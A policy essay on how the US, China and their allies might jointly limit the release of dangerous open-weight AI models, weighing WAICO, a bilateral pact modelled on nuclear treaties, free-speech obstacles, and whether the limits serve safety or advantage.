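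The allies could try to influence Chinese developers through their own market. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants Chinese models to face the same mandatory safety tests as any others. If the allies made such tests a condition for hosting a model, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to have its models tested, since Hugging Face and the biggest cloud companies are American. This would improve the models that businesses use, but a criminal could still get an untested one from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

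A WAICO rule would currently cover more of the danger because the organisation's members include China, where Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were developed. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from outside the organisation, is about three months behind Kimi, so a strict WAICO rule could delay open models from reaching a given level of ability by roughly that long. There would be no delay if American open models caught up.

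WAICO is unlikely to adopt a common rule restricting model releases. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Most of the 37 members have limited technology of their own and joined to get access to AI, so they have little reason to vote to restrict it. Nearly all the companies the rule would restrain are Chinese, and Beijing can restrain them without a council. Membership would add legitimacy and perhaps some pressure on Beijing to keep supplying models. Any state can join, but the United States would have to accept a Chinese-led body headquartered in Shanghai.

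An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover nearly every AI developer that matters today. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves, and more than a hundred other countries later joined. France and China refused and kept testing nuclear weapons in the air for years. Everyone else's restraint was still beneficial despite those tests, whereas a single published AI model could cancel the benefit of other developers' restraint.

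The developers outside such an agreement are weaker but numerous. Consensus Drift counts at least 21 national language-model projects that have trained some or all of their models from scratch. None appears close to the frontier, so the two governments might gain much more than three months. They would also have unusual power over outsiders, because most of the world's advanced chips are in their territory or come from American companies. But outsiders can build on Chinese and American weights that are already public, and developers can move, as Manus did from China to Singapore in a single summer.

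A pact between the United States and China would let the two countries able to publish the most dangerous models decide for everyone those models affect. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among people who can take a risky step may be skewed, because those who judged the step unwise may never have developed the ability to take it. Similarly, a government that chose not to build frontier AI would have no say in a two-power agreement. Opening the agreement to other countries would help only if they could change its terms as well as sign it.

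American free-speech law is another obstacle to a common rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include protections for speech, whether or not weights count as speech. Beijing might hesitate to bind Chinese companies to a treaty that an American court could suspend for American ones.

### Safety or advantage

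Sceptics of any agreement can argue that both governments' new limits have more to do with advantage than with safety. Trivium China describes a single standoff in which Beijing restricts the spread of its models abroad and Washington restricts their spread into the US. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the Chinese draft as a way to limit transfers of tools that matter for national security and competition with Washington. The draft covers the source code of large models as well as their weights, according to Saillofest's *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (2026). Source code helps a rival company build its own model, but a criminal hardly needs it to misuse a finished one. Washington exempts American open models from tests and threatens Chinese developers over distillation, which has little to do with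 whether a model is dangerous.

This objection is largely right about the motives, and those motives have practical consequences. A government that adopts a limit for advantage will drop it when the advantage ends, and will suspect the other side's inspectors of spying. It will also notice when it loses customers because of the limit. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that Washington's June order against Anthropic was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That was probably part of why the government lifted the order, but it did so after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so officials may also have got some of what they wanted.

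Governments can keep the same rule for different reasons. In the 1960s Moscow supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, while Washington wanted fewer nuclear powers and closer control of its own alliance. The treaty served both governments' aims. If Beijing refused to license the release of a model because it did not want American companies to have it, the refusal would keep the model from criminals as effectively as one made for safety reasons.

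A rule of this kind also requires less trust than most, because each government would restrain its own companies for its own purposes and would see at once if the other allowed a forbidden release. The governments would need to open their data centres to foreign inspectors only if they wanted to monitor each other's unpublished models. The agreement could begin as two national rules with the same threshold, and either side could suspend its rule if the other broke the arrangement.

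For now, though, the two governments' rules agree mostly in permitting open release. Their concerns overlap on a much narrower subject, criminals and other non-state actors using AI to write malicious code. A shared limit could start there if the two sides agreed on when a general-purpose model that writes good exploits counts as a tool for making them. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before the draft appeared, so neither government has yet had to answer that question about a model of its own.
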